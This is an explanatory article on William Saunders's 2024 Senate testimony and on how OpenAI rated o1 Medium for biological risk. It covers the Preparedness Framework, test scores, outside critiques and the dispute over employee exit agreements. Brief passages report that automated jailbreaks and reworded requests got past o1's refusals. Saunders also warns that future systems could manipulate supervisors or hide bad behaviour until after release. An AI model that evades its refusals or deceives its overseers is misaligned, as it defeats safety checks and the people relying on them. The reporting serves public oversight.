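# William Saunders's September 2024 Senate testimony on OpenAI's o1 and biological weapons risk

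## The witness, the hearing and OpenAI's risk scale

On 17 September 2024, William Saunders, a former researcher at ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, told a US Senate subcommittee that the company's newest AI system could help experts plan to reproduce a known biological threat. The system was o1, OpenAI's first family of reasoning models, which work through a problem in many steps before answering. OpenAI had published the same finding five days earlier in o1's system card, a report on the model's safety tests, and had rated the model "Medium" for biological risk, the second of four levels on its own scale. Saunders did not mention the system card or the "Medium" rating in his *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024) or in his opening remarks, as reproduced in *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2024).

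### What "Medium" meant

System cards describe how developers tested a model for safety and what they found. OpenAI published them voluntarily, and its *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) linked the practice to promises the company had made to the White House. Margaret Mitchell, who testified alongside Saunders, had helped introduce a related document, the model card, which records what a model is for and how well it works for different groups of people.

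The o1 card (OpenAI, 2024) covers o1-preview, an early version of the model, and o1-mini, a faster model that is good at coding. Much of the card concerns everyday failings such as invented facts, biased answers and compliance with forbidden requests. The biological rating comes from a later part, where OpenAI applied its Preparedness Framework, its policy for rating dangerous capabilities and deciding what it may release.

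OpenAI had issued that policy, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), nine months earlier, on 18 December 2023. It committed the company to tracking catastrophic risks, defined as those that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage or severely harm or kill many people. The framework sorts these risks into four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; persuasion; and model autonomy, which covers a model's ability to acquire resources, copy itself or improve itself without human help. Each model receives a level in every category, and the highest becomes its overall rating.

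OpenAI defined the levels for CBRN threats as follows. The right-hand column shows the consequence if a model is still at that level after its safeguards are in place.

| Level | What the model adds | What OpenAI may do |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Information about as useful as textbooks and search engines | Release the model |
| Medium | Meaningfully better help for existing experts in creating a known threat | Release the model |
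| High | Meaningfully better help that lets a person with basic training create a threat, or help that lets an expert develop a novel one | Develop it further, but not release it |
| Critical | Help that lets anyone create a known threat or lets an expert develop a highly dangerous novel one, or the ability to carry out the whole engineering process without people | Neither release it nor develop it further, except to make it safer |

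Medium and High differ mostly in who gets the help. At Medium, the model helps someone who already works in an advanced field by supplying things such as tacit knowledge (know-how that specialists learn in practice and rarely write down), supplier details or distribution plans. OpenAI reasoned that the risk stays limited because such people already have the expertise, and a reputation to lose. At High, the person helped may have taken only an introductory undergraduate biology course, and OpenAI wrote that widening access this much "requires drastic action".

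OpenAI gave no figure for how much help counts as meaningful. For cybersecurity, it gave an example of a Medium threshold, which was more than halving the time needed for key tasks. For CBRN, it gave only a verbal description, and its sample scorecard had placeholders for test results. It called its thresholds speculative and expected to revise them. Two careful assessors could therefore disagree about whether the same biological results put a model at Medium.

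OpenAI rated each model twice. The pre-mitigation level was for a version without the safety training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Testers could also tune that version for the misuse in question, to see the worst case they knew how to produce. The post-mitigation level was for the model with its safeguards. Release depended only on the post-mitigation level, which had to be Medium or below. A model that scored High before mitigation could still be released if safeguards brought it down to Medium. OpenAI counted restricting access to trusted users as a possible safeguard.

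Medium was therefore the highest level a released model could have. The rating on o1 meant that OpenAI had found a danger it considered real but limited, and that its own rules still allowed the model's release.

OpenAI also made these decisions internally. Its Preparedness team runs the tests and reports to the Safety Advisory Group, whose members OpenAI's leadership appoints. Under the framework, the group advises, but the chief executive or a delegate decides, with or without the group's participation, and the board of directors can reverse the decision. In the o1 card, OpenAI described a larger role for the group, writing that it "determines a risk level for each category". Independent auditors were to check the evaluations, but only at a frequency set by the group or when OpenAI's leadership or board requested it.

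When the framework launched, Aleksander Madry, then OpenAI's head of preparedness, explained it to Axios by saying "We really need to have science" (*OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk*, 2023). Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023 and was another of the four witnesses, told the senators that the idea behind the framework was good. But according to Hendrix's transcript, she added that people had raised concerns about how well OpenAI could comply with it, and that the company had reportedly reassigned the expert it brought in to run the team.

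OpenAI's last biological threat rating before o1 was Low, which it gave GPT-4o on 8 August 2024, five weeks before the o1 card. It had launched GPT-4o in May. OpenAI had randomly assigned experts and novices to answer questions about creating a biological threat using the internet, GPT-4o, or a research version of GPT-4o trained not to refuse. The questions, which OpenAI designed with the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific, covered the process from the first idea through acquiring and growing an agent to formulating and releasing it. In a separate automated test of tacit knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting, GPT-4o scored 69 per cent. OpenAI concluded that the model did not advance biological threat creation enough to reach Medium.

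GPT-4o's overall rating was nevertheless Medium, because of persuasion. Its written arguments had changed people's political opinions more than human-written ones in three of twelve comparisons, which OpenAI judged just enough for a Medium rating. The o1 models were also Medium overall, with Medium for persuasion and Low for cybersecurity and autonomy. Only the CBRN level rose between GPT-4o and o1, and Saunders raised that change in his Senate testimony.

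### Saunders and the agreements on leaving OpenAI

Saunders, who was not a biologist, has a master's degree in computer science from the University of Waterloo and had worked at Google and at Ought, an AI research organisation, according to *William Saunders*, a staff profile from the AI testing group ARC Evals. He joined OpenAI in 2021 and spent three years on its Alignment team, which became the Superalignment team. Its task was to find ways to control AI systems that become more capable than the people supervising them.

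He described his work at OpenAI in *William S's Shortform*, on the internet forum LessWrong. He first worked on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose output people cannot easily check, and helped develop a method in which one language model critiques another's output to point out mistakes. Later he used language models to explain features inside other models, and managed a team of four whose work led to a publicly released tool for examining models. He resigned on 15 February 2024, seven months before OpenAI published the o1 card. In his statement to the Senate, he did not claim to have helped test the model.

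Saunders did know first-hand how OpenAI treated its safety researchers, and others had already spoken about it. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who jointly led the Superalignment team, left in May 2024. Fortune (2024) reported Leike's public complaint that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Saunders gave the senators a related reason for leaving. He had lost faith that OpenAI would make responsible decisions by itself about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the company defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

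Former OpenAI employees who spoke like this had recently risked losing their equity. In the same month as the two resignations, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that departing employees faced an agreement with non-disclosure and non-disparagement terms. It barred them for life from criticising the company, and even acknowledging that the agreement existed was a breach. Anyone who refused to sign, or signed and later broke the terms, could lose all the equity they had already earned, which Piper thought was likely worth millions of dollars. One of the first commenters on William S's post about his resignation asked whether he had signed such an agreement, and another commenter answered by quoting Piper's report.

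The form of the equity gave OpenAI further leverage over former staff. Commenters on the same page explained that employees held profit participation units, which are contractual rights to a share of future profits, and could sell them only in a yearly sale that OpenAI controlled. Even without cancelling a critic's units, OpenAI could prevent the critic from selling them.

OpenAI began to back down within days of Piper's report and told former employees in May that it was releasing them from the non-disparagement terms. On 4 June 2024, Saunders and other current and former employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which he attached in full to his Senate statement. The signatories argued that AI companies hold a great deal of private information about what their systems can do and how well their protections work, but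 have only weak duties to share it with governments and none to share it with the public. They said employees can fill this gap, but ordinary whistleblower protections give them little help because those laws concern illegal conduct and many of the risks "are not yet regulated".

That argument applies neatly to a case such as o1's. No law set a limit on biological capability, so an employee who believed that OpenAI had rated a model too low would have had no offence to report. The signatories asked companies for four commitments:

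- not to enforce agreements against risk-related criticism, or retaliate for it by interfering with equity
- to set up an anonymous channel to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert organisation
- to support open criticism, as long as employees protect trade secrets
- not to punish staff who disclose confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

The signatories accepted that once an adequate anonymous channel exists, employees should try it before making their concerns public.

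### The senators' letters and OpenAI's answers

The complaints reached Congress by several routes over the summer. In July, OpenAI whistleblowers told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets, that the company's agreements broke federal law. They alleged that the agreements made no exception for reports to the SEC, required employees to get OpenAI's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and made them waive the payments Congress created to reward whistleblowers.

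On 22 July, five senators (Democrats Brian Schatz, Ben Ray Luján, Peter Welch and Mark Warner, and independent Angus King) sent twelve questions to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. In their U.S. Senate letter (2024), they asked him to confirm that OpenAI would not enforce permanent non-disparagement agreements, and to remove any other terms that could penalise critics, such as the power to exclude them from equity sales. They also asked whether independent experts could test OpenAI's systems before release, and whether the company would give its next major model to government agencies for testing.

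Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July. According to a report carried by NDTV, he said OpenAI would keep its promise to devote 20 per cent of its computing resources to safety research over several years, and would not enforce non-disparagement agreements unless they were mutual. Altman said on social media that the company was working on an agreement to give the US AI Safety Institute, a federal testing body, early access to its next model.

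The next day Chuck Grassley, a senior Republican, also wrote to Altman. According to a Washington Post report that ran in the Press Herald, he asked how OpenAI had changed its employee agreements, how often employees had asked to take concerns to federal authorities, and whether the SEC was investigating the company. He set a deadline of 15 August. His staff had already asked twice in July for copies of the agreements, and a spokesperson said OpenAI had not provided them.

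OpenAI first responded through the press. Its spokesperson Liz Bourgeois said that the company's policy protected the right to raise issues with any government agency and that in May it had voided the non-disparagement terms "for all current and former employees". She did not mention the exception that Kwon's letter made for mutual agreements. Altman said that OpenAI had never used the provisions that let it cancel vested equity and had voided them too.

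These answers did not satisfy Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan, who sent OpenAI another list of questions on 8 August. According to their U.S. Senate letter (2024), OpenAI claimed to have opened an anonymous "Integrity Line" in March 2024, a month after Saunders resigned. Warren and Trahan asked how many reports it had received and how many had reached the board. They also asked whether the AI Safety Institute could delay or stop a release, or only look at the model beforehand. Their letter is unreliable on one point, because they quoted the June open letter as announcing that its signatories had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly", and those words do not appear in the text that Saunders gave the Senate.

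The three letters were mostly about the freedom to speak and the thoroughness of testing. The lawmakers did not propose in any of them a level of biological capability at which OpenAI should hold a model back.

### What the subcommittee could do

The hearing was part of a series that began before the dispute over exit agreements. Senator Richard Blumenthal's office, in *Blumenthal & Hawley to Hold Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, counted it as the sixth hearing on AI in that Congress by the Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was its senior Republican. Altman had testified at the first hearing, in May 2023. At this one, Hawley contrasted the witnesses with the executives who had testified earlier and who, he said, always seemed to have a large financial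 interest in what they were saying.

Saunders testified alongside Toner, Mitchell and David Evan Harris, who had worked on responsible AI at Meta. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2024) lists the hearing for 2 p.m. in Room 226 of the Dirksen Senate Office Building. Princeton CITP's *How to Conduct AI Oversight*, written by an attendee, describes the hearing's purpose as finding out how and why the government should regulate the industry.

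A hearing like this gathers evidence in public. Blumenthal put the witnesses under oath, entered their full written statements in the record and gave each senator five minutes for questions. This process can give an insider's account more weight than a forum post, and senators can cite the testimony when they argue for a bill. But changing the law requires a bill passed by both chambers of Congress and, ordinarily, signed by the president. The subcommittee had no power to order OpenAI to withdraw o1 or change the threshold between Medium and High risk.

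Blumenthal and Hawley did have a plan for legislation. They had drawn up a framework in 2023, and their subcommittee held a hearing on AI legislation on 12 September that year. According to Tiber Creek Group's *Oversight of AI* (2023), a consultancy's memo on that session, the discussion ranged over accountability, national security, children's safety, jobs and intellectual property. A year later Blumenthal still called the framework a draft. As he summarised it for Saunders and the other witnesses, it had four main parts:

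- a licensing regime, with transparency requirements, for companies engaged in high-risk AI development
- an independent oversight body with expertise in AI, which would work with other agencies to administer and enforce the law
- rules on watermarking and on disclosing when AI is in use
- liability for AI companies whose products breach privacy, violate civil rights or cause other harm

Licensing and the oversight body are the proposals most relevant to a rating such as o1's. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI wrote the definitions, ran the tests and decided on release. The senators' plan would have moved some of that authority to the government. Blumenthal did not explain in his summary what would make AI development "high-risk", so it is unclear from the summary whether helping experts with a known biological threat would have qualified.

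He also did not list whistleblower protection among the framework's parts. Saunders, Toner and Mitchell all asked for it that afternoon, and it later became the subject of a separate bill. Saunders also endorsed the independent oversight body and transparency requirements in the senators' plan, and asked for third-party testing before and after a model's release.

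## How OpenAI rated o1 Medium for biological risk, 12 September 2024

OpenAI gave o1-preview and o1-mini the same biological rating and justified it with three claims in the o1 card:

- The models "can help experts with the operational planning of reproducing a known biological threat", which was enough for Medium.
- The risk is limited because those experts already know the field well, although the capability may be an early sign of what later models will do.
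- The models do not enable non-experts to create a biological threat, because that takes "hands-on laboratory skills that the models cannot replace".

OpenAI could support the claim about experts by showing that the models helped them. The claim about non-experts was harder to support, because OpenAI had to show that the models did not give them meaningful help. It also mattered more, because a model that did give non-experts such help would have been rated High, and OpenAI's rules did not allow it to release a model at that level. The remark about limited risk nearly repeated a sentence OpenAI had written in the Preparedness Framework in December 2023 to explain where it had drawn the line for Medium, and was not a test result.

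The rating formally covered all CBRN threats, but OpenAI based it on biology, where it thought the barriers to causing a catastrophe were lowest. It also ran several general biology and chemistry question sets as background and left their results out of the card. Under the framework, a model could also reach High by enabling an expert to develop a novel threat. But OpenAI did not mention novel threats in its biological summary or describe any of its six tests as measuring that ability.

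### Three versions of o1-preview

OpenAI reported scores for three versions of o1-preview: a pre-mitigation version, a near-final version that had safety training but was still in development, and the final version released to the public. For o1-mini, it reported scores for one pre-mitigation and one post-mitigation version.

Safety training can lower a score without removing any knowledge, because a model that refuses to answer gets no credit. The pre-mitigation scores therefore usually better show what o1 could do for someone who bypassed its refusals. OpenAI relied on them for the tests that used long written answers. For the multiple-choice tests, it gave pre-mitigation and near-final scores. It gave a final score for only one biological test. OpenAI wrote that the final model had shown "slight further improvements on several evaluations" and that it had noted these where appropriate.

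### Written answers and expert judges

OpenAI's main evidence came from long-form questions about creating a biological threat, like those it had used for GPT-4o. The questions tested whether a model could accurately supply sensitive information at each of five stages. Both pre-mitigation o1 models did well on the four practical stages, often much better than GPT-4o, but poorly on the ideas stage.

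The pre-mitigation version of o1-preview marked these answers, including its own. OpenAI compared the model's marks with those of a biosecurity expert and adjusted the marking scheme in response. It did not publish how often the model and the expert agreed.

Human judges gave a more independent view. OpenAI showed 44 biology experts pairs of answers to long-form questions, one from a model and one from a human expert, and asked which was more accurate, which was easier to understand and which procedure would be easier to carry out in a laboratory. The judges made 5,575 comparisons, about 127 each. A model as good as the human experts would win half the time.

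On accuracy, GPT-4o won 51.5 per cent of its comparisons, about level with the experts. The pre-mitigation o1-preview won 72.4 per cent and the pre-mitigation o1-mini 67.4 per cent. On ease of execution, o1-mini won 79.6 per cent and o1-preview 74.3 per cent. On ease of understanding, o1-preview won 69.5 per cent, while o1-mini was level with the experts.

The o1 models were beating strong human answers. OpenAI drew each human answer at random from the three that had scored highest when experts with internet access answered the questions for the GPT-4o study, and it evened out differences in style. But the judges only estimated how easily someone could follow a procedure, and nobody tried one out. OpenAI left out the overall win rates for the post-mitigation models because those models consistently refused to answer at certain stages.

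In a smaller test, six biology experts answered long-form questions over a week while talking with the pre-mitigation o1-preview. All six found it significantly useful beyond what the internet offered and said it sped up their searches. Two said it helped significantly by providing information they would not have found online. The experts also complained that it invented citations and had trouble with the details of very long protocols, and some preferred the internet for narrow questions.

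The evidence from the judges and the six users reasonably supports a Medium rating. It does not measure how much better experts perform with o1. OpenAI described the week-long test as a comparison of experts with and without the model, but published their opinions and no scores. For GPT-4o, a month earlier, it had run a randomised comparison that included novices.

In the sample scorecard of its 2023 framework, OpenAI had also outlined a test in which undergraduates with some biology coursework would use either a search engine alone or a search engine and a GPT model. OpenAI reported no test of novices using o1, so it relied on indirect evidence of laboratory skill for its claim about non-experts.

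### Tests of laboratory skill

OpenAI tested whether models could do some of a laboratory assistant's computer work by themselves. The three tasks were finding a record in a public genetic database, using a protein-structure tool and ordering DNA from a supplier. Each model attempted each task ten times, and OpenAI tried more than one software set-up.

The post-mitigation o1-preview found the database record every time with one set-up, but never with another that gave it a web browser. The pre-mitigation versions of both o1 models failed at all three tasks, while GPT-4 Turbo, an older model, did best overall. OpenAI concluded that models could not yet automate this kind of work. That described the results fairly, but the swing from 0 to 100 per cent between set-ups means that some of the failures probably came from the surrounding software.

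The remaining evidence was three multiple-choice tests. Two, ProtocolQA and Cloning Scenarios, belong to LAB-Bench, FutureHouse's public set of questions about practical biology research. ProtocolQA questions are about what has gone wrong in a written laboratory protocol and how to fix it. Cloning Scenarios questions are about the results of complicated experiments that copy and join pieces of DNA.

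OpenAI made the third test with Gryphon Scientific and kept it private. Some questions cover tacit knowledge, which an outsider could find only by knowing people in the field or tracking down the scientists who wrote the relevant papers. Others cover troubleshooting, and OpenAI intended them to be obscure to anyone who had not tried the procedure.

For each question, OpenAI took a model's most common answer from 32 attempts. The table shows the share it got right.

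| Test | Questions | GPT-4o | o1-preview, pre-mitigation | o1-preview, near-final | o1-preview, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | 108 | 57.4% | 74.5% | 73.1% | 81% |
| Cloning Scenarios | 33 | 39.4% | 39.4% | 36.4% | Not published |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Not published | 66.7% | 69.1% | 66.7% | Not published |

Only ProtocolQA shows a clear advance on GPT-4o. The final model scored about eight points higher on it than the near-final one, a gain OpenAI called "nontrivial", so it matters which version was tested. In its framework, OpenAI had promised to repeat its tests as often as necessary to catch any non-trivial change in capability, yet it published no final scores for the other two multiple-choice tests. Those scores may have barely changed, since OpenAI said it had noted improvements where appropriate, but it did not explicitly say that they had barely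 changed.

Both versions of o1-mini also scored 39.4 per cent on Cloning Scenarios, answering 13 of 33 questions correctly. The near-final o1-preview got 12. Each question is worth about three percentage points, so this test could not have detected a small difference between models.

OpenAI wrote that the pre-mitigation o1-preview and o1-mini had "non-trivially" outperformed GPT-4o on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. That wording is generous, since their leads were 2.4 and 3.3 points respectively, and both post-mitigation models scored the same as GPT-4o. In August, OpenAI had reported 69 per cent for GPT-4o on what appears to be the same test, using the most common of ten answers. GPT-4o's score had therefore varied by about as much as the advantage OpenAI claimed for o1-preview.

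### From scores to a rating

OpenAI's Preparedness team connected test results to risk levels using "indicators", which were results that pointed to a particular level if a model reached them. The Safety Advisory Group reviewed the indicators and the levels they implied. When a model reached a threshold, or seemed to be approaching one, the group examined the data further before deciding. The rating was therefore a judgment informed by the scores rather than the output of a formula.

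OpenAI did not publish the biological thresholds in the o1 card. The card shows that o1-preview beat human experts on accuracy 72 per cent of the time, but not what win rate OpenAI had associated with Medium, or what result on any test would have pointed to High. OpenAI had been more definite about persuasion in August, when it wrote that it had judged GPT-4o against thresholds registered in advance. OpenAI also did not explain how the group had weighed conflicting test results, such as a large gain on ProtocolQA and none on Cloning Scenarios.

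The group rated the pre-mitigation models Medium for CBRN, then gave the post-mitigation models the same rating "to err on the side of caution". In the framework, OpenAI had expected safeguards to lower the overall risk level in most cases. OpenAI did not specify in the card what had made the group cautious about o1.

OpenAI's own results gave good reasons for caution. The post-mitigation models refused many dangerous biological questions, but automated jailbreaks, which keep altering a refused request until the model answers, often got past the refusals. Across harmful requests in general, not only biological ones, o1-preview resisted these jailbreaks 44 per cent of the time and o1-mini only 15 per cent. Outside scientists also found that refusals were inconsistent for some biological requests with both legitimate and harmful uses. If the group had lowered the rating to Low, it would have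 been relying on refusals that testers had defeated.

The cautious rating also had little practical effect on OpenAI, because it could still release a model rated Medium, so the choice between Medium and High mattered more.

### Did the tests rule out High?

Luca Righetti of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy published a detailed critique of that decision in the autumn of 2024. Righetti wrote in a personal capacity and disclosed that Open Philanthropy had funded ProtocolQA and Cloning Scenarios. Righetti accepted that o1-preview was at least Medium risk and examined whether OpenAI had good evidence that the model could not meaningfully help a novice.

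Righetti argued that a test can rule out a High rating only if it is clearly easier than helping a novice with the laboratory work and the model clearly fails it. A model could fail a harder test and still be useful to a novice. If the model does well on an easier test, or gets a score that nobody can interpret, it might also be capable of helping a novice with the laboratory work, so the test doesn't rule out High.

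ProtocolQA meets the first condition. Choosing the right correction to a written protocol is easier than guiding a beginner through a procedure that keeps going wrong, so a clear failure would have been good evidence for OpenAI's Medium rating. But the final o1-preview scored 81 per cent, while FutureHouse's human experts had scored about 79 per cent with internet access, a difference of about two questions out of 108. OpenAI did not include the human score in the system card, so a reader would not have known that the model had matched the experts.

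Righetti mistakenly attributed the 74.5 per cent score to the near-final model, when it belonged to the pre-mitigation one. The error does not affect the argument, because the comparison with experts uses the final score.

The tacit-knowledge test is harder to assess. OpenAI published neither sample questions nor an expert score, so 69.1 per cent could be a failure or close to the best anyone could do. Righetti pointed out that well-known question sets contain many faulty items, citing estimates that only 74 per cent of the questions in GPQA, a graduate-level science test, had uncontroversially correct answers and that only 43 per cent of the virology questions in a popular general-knowledge test were free of errors. If OpenAI's private test had similar faults, which nobody outside the company could check, a real expert might not score much above 69 per cent.

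Cloning Scenarios is the only one of the three tests on which o1-preview was clearly behind experts. The model scored 39.4 per cent, roughly halfway between random guessing, at about 20 per cent, and FutureHouse's experts, at about 60. But doing well on this test may well be harder than helping a novice. FutureHouse designed it to show whether models can assist professional biologists with new research, and the experts needed specialised software and typically took between 10 minutes and an hour per question. Some biological threats also involve no cloning of this kind. A model could therefore do badly on this test and still give a novice useful help with other tasks.

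OpenAI had also given o1-preview a harder version of the task than it gave the experts. The model had no DNA software and had to answer in one go, while a person can break a problem into smaller steps. Righetti suggested that a novice working with the model might do better than the model alone. OpenAI's work on GPT-4o provided some evidence for this. Novices had scored 20 to 30 per cent on long-form biological questions with the internet and 50 to 70 per cent with GPT-4o's help, yet in the o1 card GPT-4o by itself seemed to score close to zero on long-form questions. Righetti cautioned that OpenAI might have changed the questions or the marking between the two studies, so the comparison is only suggestive.

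Results on BioLP-bench, which OpenAI did not report, gave further grounds for doubt. Like ProtocolQA, BioLP-bench measures how well models find mistakes in laboratory protocols. GPT-4o scored 17 per cent and o1-preview 36 per cent, compared with an estimated 38 per cent for experts. These experts were graduate students, while those who took ProtocolQA had doctorates, so matching the "expert" score does not mean quite the same thing on both tests.

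Righetti also thought OpenAI should have estimated how much better people would get at using the model after its release. Anthropic, a rival developer, had done this for Claude 3. The model did not trigger Anthropic's hard CBRN tests, but Anthropic estimated a 30 per cent chance that it would trigger at least one within three months. Such a forecast mattered because OpenAI had promised in its framework to hold back even a model that it only expected to reach High until safeguards were ready. OpenAI described o1's biological ability as a possible sign of future developments, but published no estimate of when they might occur.

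Righetti concluded that the published tests did not settle whether o1-preview was High risk, and that OpenAI might not know either. This seems right, because each of the three tests either fails at least one of the conditions or cannot be shown to meet both, and combining them does not fix this.

A finding by the outside scientists makes OpenAI's confidence look more questionable. They judged o1-preview significantly better than existing models at proposing and explaining biological laboratory protocols, and called those protocols "plausible, thorough, and comprehensive enough for novices". OpenAI reported this in an appendix but did not discuss it alongside the claim about non-experts. The scientists were describing ordinary research, and a clear protocol does not give a beginner practical laboratory skill. But explaining a procedure at a novice's level is part of the help that would move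 a model towards a High rating.

### What can be said for OpenAI

OpenAI had a sensible reason to believe that laboratory skill would still stop most novices. In July 2024, OpenAI (2024) announced a study with Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, to test how much its models help people do physical laboratory work. OpenAI argued that written tests do not fully capture laboratory skills. Someone who can describe a step on paper may find it much harder to perform with real samples.

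On that view, a high score on ProtocolQA should not have alarmed anyone by itself. A model that finds errors in a written protocol cannot detect that a beginner is mishandling a sample or that the equipment is faulty. Some other results also suggest that o1 had limits. The outside scientists found that it could not design DNA constructs without external tools and got basic steps wrong. In chemistry, it gave plausible protocols but left out serious hazards, which would make them dangerous for a novice to follow.

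Later government tests lend OpenAI some further support. The US and British AI Safety Institutes tested the fuller version of o1 before its release in December 2024. Their joint report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) includes the American institute's biological results, but the British institute withheld its own. The American institute found that o1 was weaker than human experts on ProtocolQA. This does not directly contradict the 81 per cent in OpenAI's card, because the model and the scoring were different. The American institute required an answer to every question, and gave the human experts credit for a random guess whenever they declined to answer.

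The American institute also rewrote some LAB-Bench questions about DNA and protein sequences so that models had to answer without seeing any options, and most scores fell. Multiple-choice tests can therefore overstate a model's knowledge, and OpenAI's three tests may have done so for o1-preview.

But the same report supports Righetti's point about test conditions. When the institute gave the December model DNA software and took its most common answer from 20 attempts, the model matched human experts on Cloning Scenarios. The software alone made only a marginal difference, so much of the improvement seems to have come from combining repeated attempts. In September, OpenAI had combined 32 attempts without the software, and o1-preview still scored well below the experts. The December result shows that an apparent gap between a model and experts on this test could disappear within three months,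 with a newer model and a better set-up, but it does not show what o1-preview could have done.

US AISI and UK AISI concluded from this that multiple-choice tests can give a preliminary indication, especially when a model is far behind experts. Once a model reaches expert level, testers need other methods, such as studies in which people attempt real laboratory tasks with and without its help. Without such studies, US AISI remained uncertain about what o1's biological abilities meant for real-world risk. It was less sure than OpenAI, even though it had more evidence than OpenAI published in September.

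The Los Alamos study was meant to provide the missing kind of evidence. OpenAI said that experts and novices would carry out a harmless protocol that stood in for more dangerous work, and that researchers would measure how much GPT-4o improved their completion rate and accuracy. In its announcement, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024) mentioned only experts as participants. It also wrote that existing research had not assessed how such models might lower the barrier for non-experts.

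In July OpenAI's own partner regarded the effect on non-experts as unstudied, and in September OpenAI stated that o1 did not enable them. OpenAI said in the o1 card that it was still developing laboratory tests with Los Alamos and had used the LAB-Bench questions as an early indicator. It released o1-preview without reporting any results from the Los Alamos study, which it had in any case announced as a test of GPT-4o. The plan for laboratory tests shows that OpenAI understood the weakness of its written tests, but it does not make up for that weakness. If written tests are weak evidence about laboratory skill, they are just as weak when OpenAI uses them to show that a danger is absent.

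OpenAI deserves credit for how much it published. It described each test, separated most results by version and included unflattering material such as the scientists' comment about novices. Righetti could criticize the reasoning in detail only because OpenAI had published so much of it, and praised the Preparedness team for that. Righetti added that other companies published much less about their methods.

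### How long outsiders had

OpenAI recruited outside experts to look for dangers in o1. They worked from early August to mid-September, using whichever version was available at the time, and included the scientists who assessed biology and chemistry. OpenAI published the scientists' views as short comments but did not ask them to assign a risk level, and it reported no independent rating of biological risk.

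METR, a research non-profit that assesses whether advanced AI could cause catastrophes, had a more formal role, though it tested o1's ability to act autonomously rather than biological risk. It received an early version of o1-preview on 26 August, o1-mini on 28 August and o1-preview itself on 3 September. It stopped testing on 9 September, three days before the release, so it had six days with the model closest to the one the public would use.

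METR gave the models multi-step tasks in a virtual computer environment. With a basic set-up, the models struggled to use tools and respond to feedback. After METR adapted the software to suit them, they performed about as well as the best public model at the time, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With the adapted software, o1-preview also made non-trivial progress on two of seven difficult AI research tasks, but it performed somewhat below the best public model on those tasks.

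Even so, METR said it could not confidently set an upper bound on what the models could do. The models' reasoning and planning were strong, a small amount of work on the software had substantially improved their results, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. METR believed that its scores were underestimates and that only a small proportion of o1-preview's failures reflected fundamental limits.

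METR did not test biology, so this does not show that OpenAI's biological rating was wrong. But METR faced the same difficulty that OpenAI faced with non-experts. A model's failure on a test shows that it lacks an ability only if the testers have tried hard enough to make it succeed, and METR had little chance to do that in six days.

OpenAI has given outside testers wider access to some later models. The biosecurity group SecureBio examined pre-release versions of one and found that rewording a request could weaken the model's refusals. For GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR (2026) received the final version, a "railfree" version and the model's unedited reasoning, but OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published.

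## What Saunders told the senators, 17 September 2024

Saunders mentioned the o1 finding in one sentence, about a third of the way through a short opening statement on artificial general intelligence. He spoke second of the four witnesses, none of whom then worked at OpenAI. Toner, by then a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, spoke first. Harris, who spoke third, had spent five years on Facebook's and Meta's civic integrity and responsible AI teams, and told the senators that neither team still existed. Mitchell, a former Google researcher who was by then chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, spoke last.

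### The opening statement

Saunders gave the subcommittee a text headed "Oral Testimony" and read it out almost word for word. He began by saying that companies like OpenAI were raising billions of dollars to build AGI and were getting closer, and he cited o1, which he called "GPT-o1", as evidence. In high school he had trained for years for an international computer science competition. He said OpenAI's new system had gone from failing to qualify for it to winning a gold medal, a better result than his own. He saw "significant gaps to close", but thought it plausible that someone could build an AGI system in as little as three years.

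He then said that AGI, besides upending the economy, could cause a catastrophe by carrying out cyberattacks on its own or by "assisting in the creation of novel biological weapons". Saunders next called o1 "the first system to show steps towards biological weapons risk", since it was "capable of helping experts in planning to reproduce a known biological threat". He added that without rigorous testing, developers "might miss this kind of dangerous capability".

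The sentence gave the senators a present-day sign of the danger Saunders expected from AGI, and it introduced his argument about testing with a capability that testers had caught. He did not accuse OpenAI of hiding what o1 could do or ask the company to withdraw it. But within two sentences he moved from novel weapons made with a future system to a known threat reproduced by experts with a current system, and he did not point out the difference.

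Saunders criticized how OpenAI tested its models. He wrote that the company had pioneered parts of this work but had "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor". At the hearing he said "speed of deployment over rigor", according to both Hendrix's transcript and TechTarget's *Former OpenAI associates fear AGI, lack of U.S. AI policy*. The spoken version makes it a little clearer that he objected to haste. Seven weeks earlier, according to NDTV, Kwon had promised five senators "rigorous safety protocols at every stage of our process". Saunders gave no example of a rushed test in his opening statement. He also warned of "a real risk" that OpenAI would miss important dangers in future systems.

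Saunders expected foreign governments and others to try to steal AGI, and said OpenAI had not made internal security a priority while he worked there. He said that for long periods, weaknesses in its systems would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass access controls and steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4, though he did not say that anyone had done so.

Saunders also described the difficulties of the Superalignment team, on which he had worked. Developers train current systems by having people reward them when they appear to do the right thing. Saunders warned that this would not be enough for a system that could manipulate its supervisors or hide bad behaviour until after its release. His team was supposed to find better methods, but "we had to figure it out as we went along". By the hearing, the team no longer existed, and its leaders and many key researchers had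 resigned "after struggling to get the resources they needed". He gave no figures, so the senators could not compare this complaint with Kwon's assurance about computing resources for safety research.

Saunders predicted that OpenAI would say it was improving. He and other former employees doubted it would be ready in time, and he thought every company in the industry had the same incentive to rush. He asked Congress for the following, adding some of the detail about whistleblowers later, in answer to a question:

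- a clear point of contact in government for employees, with the expertise to understand their concerns and some ability to act on them
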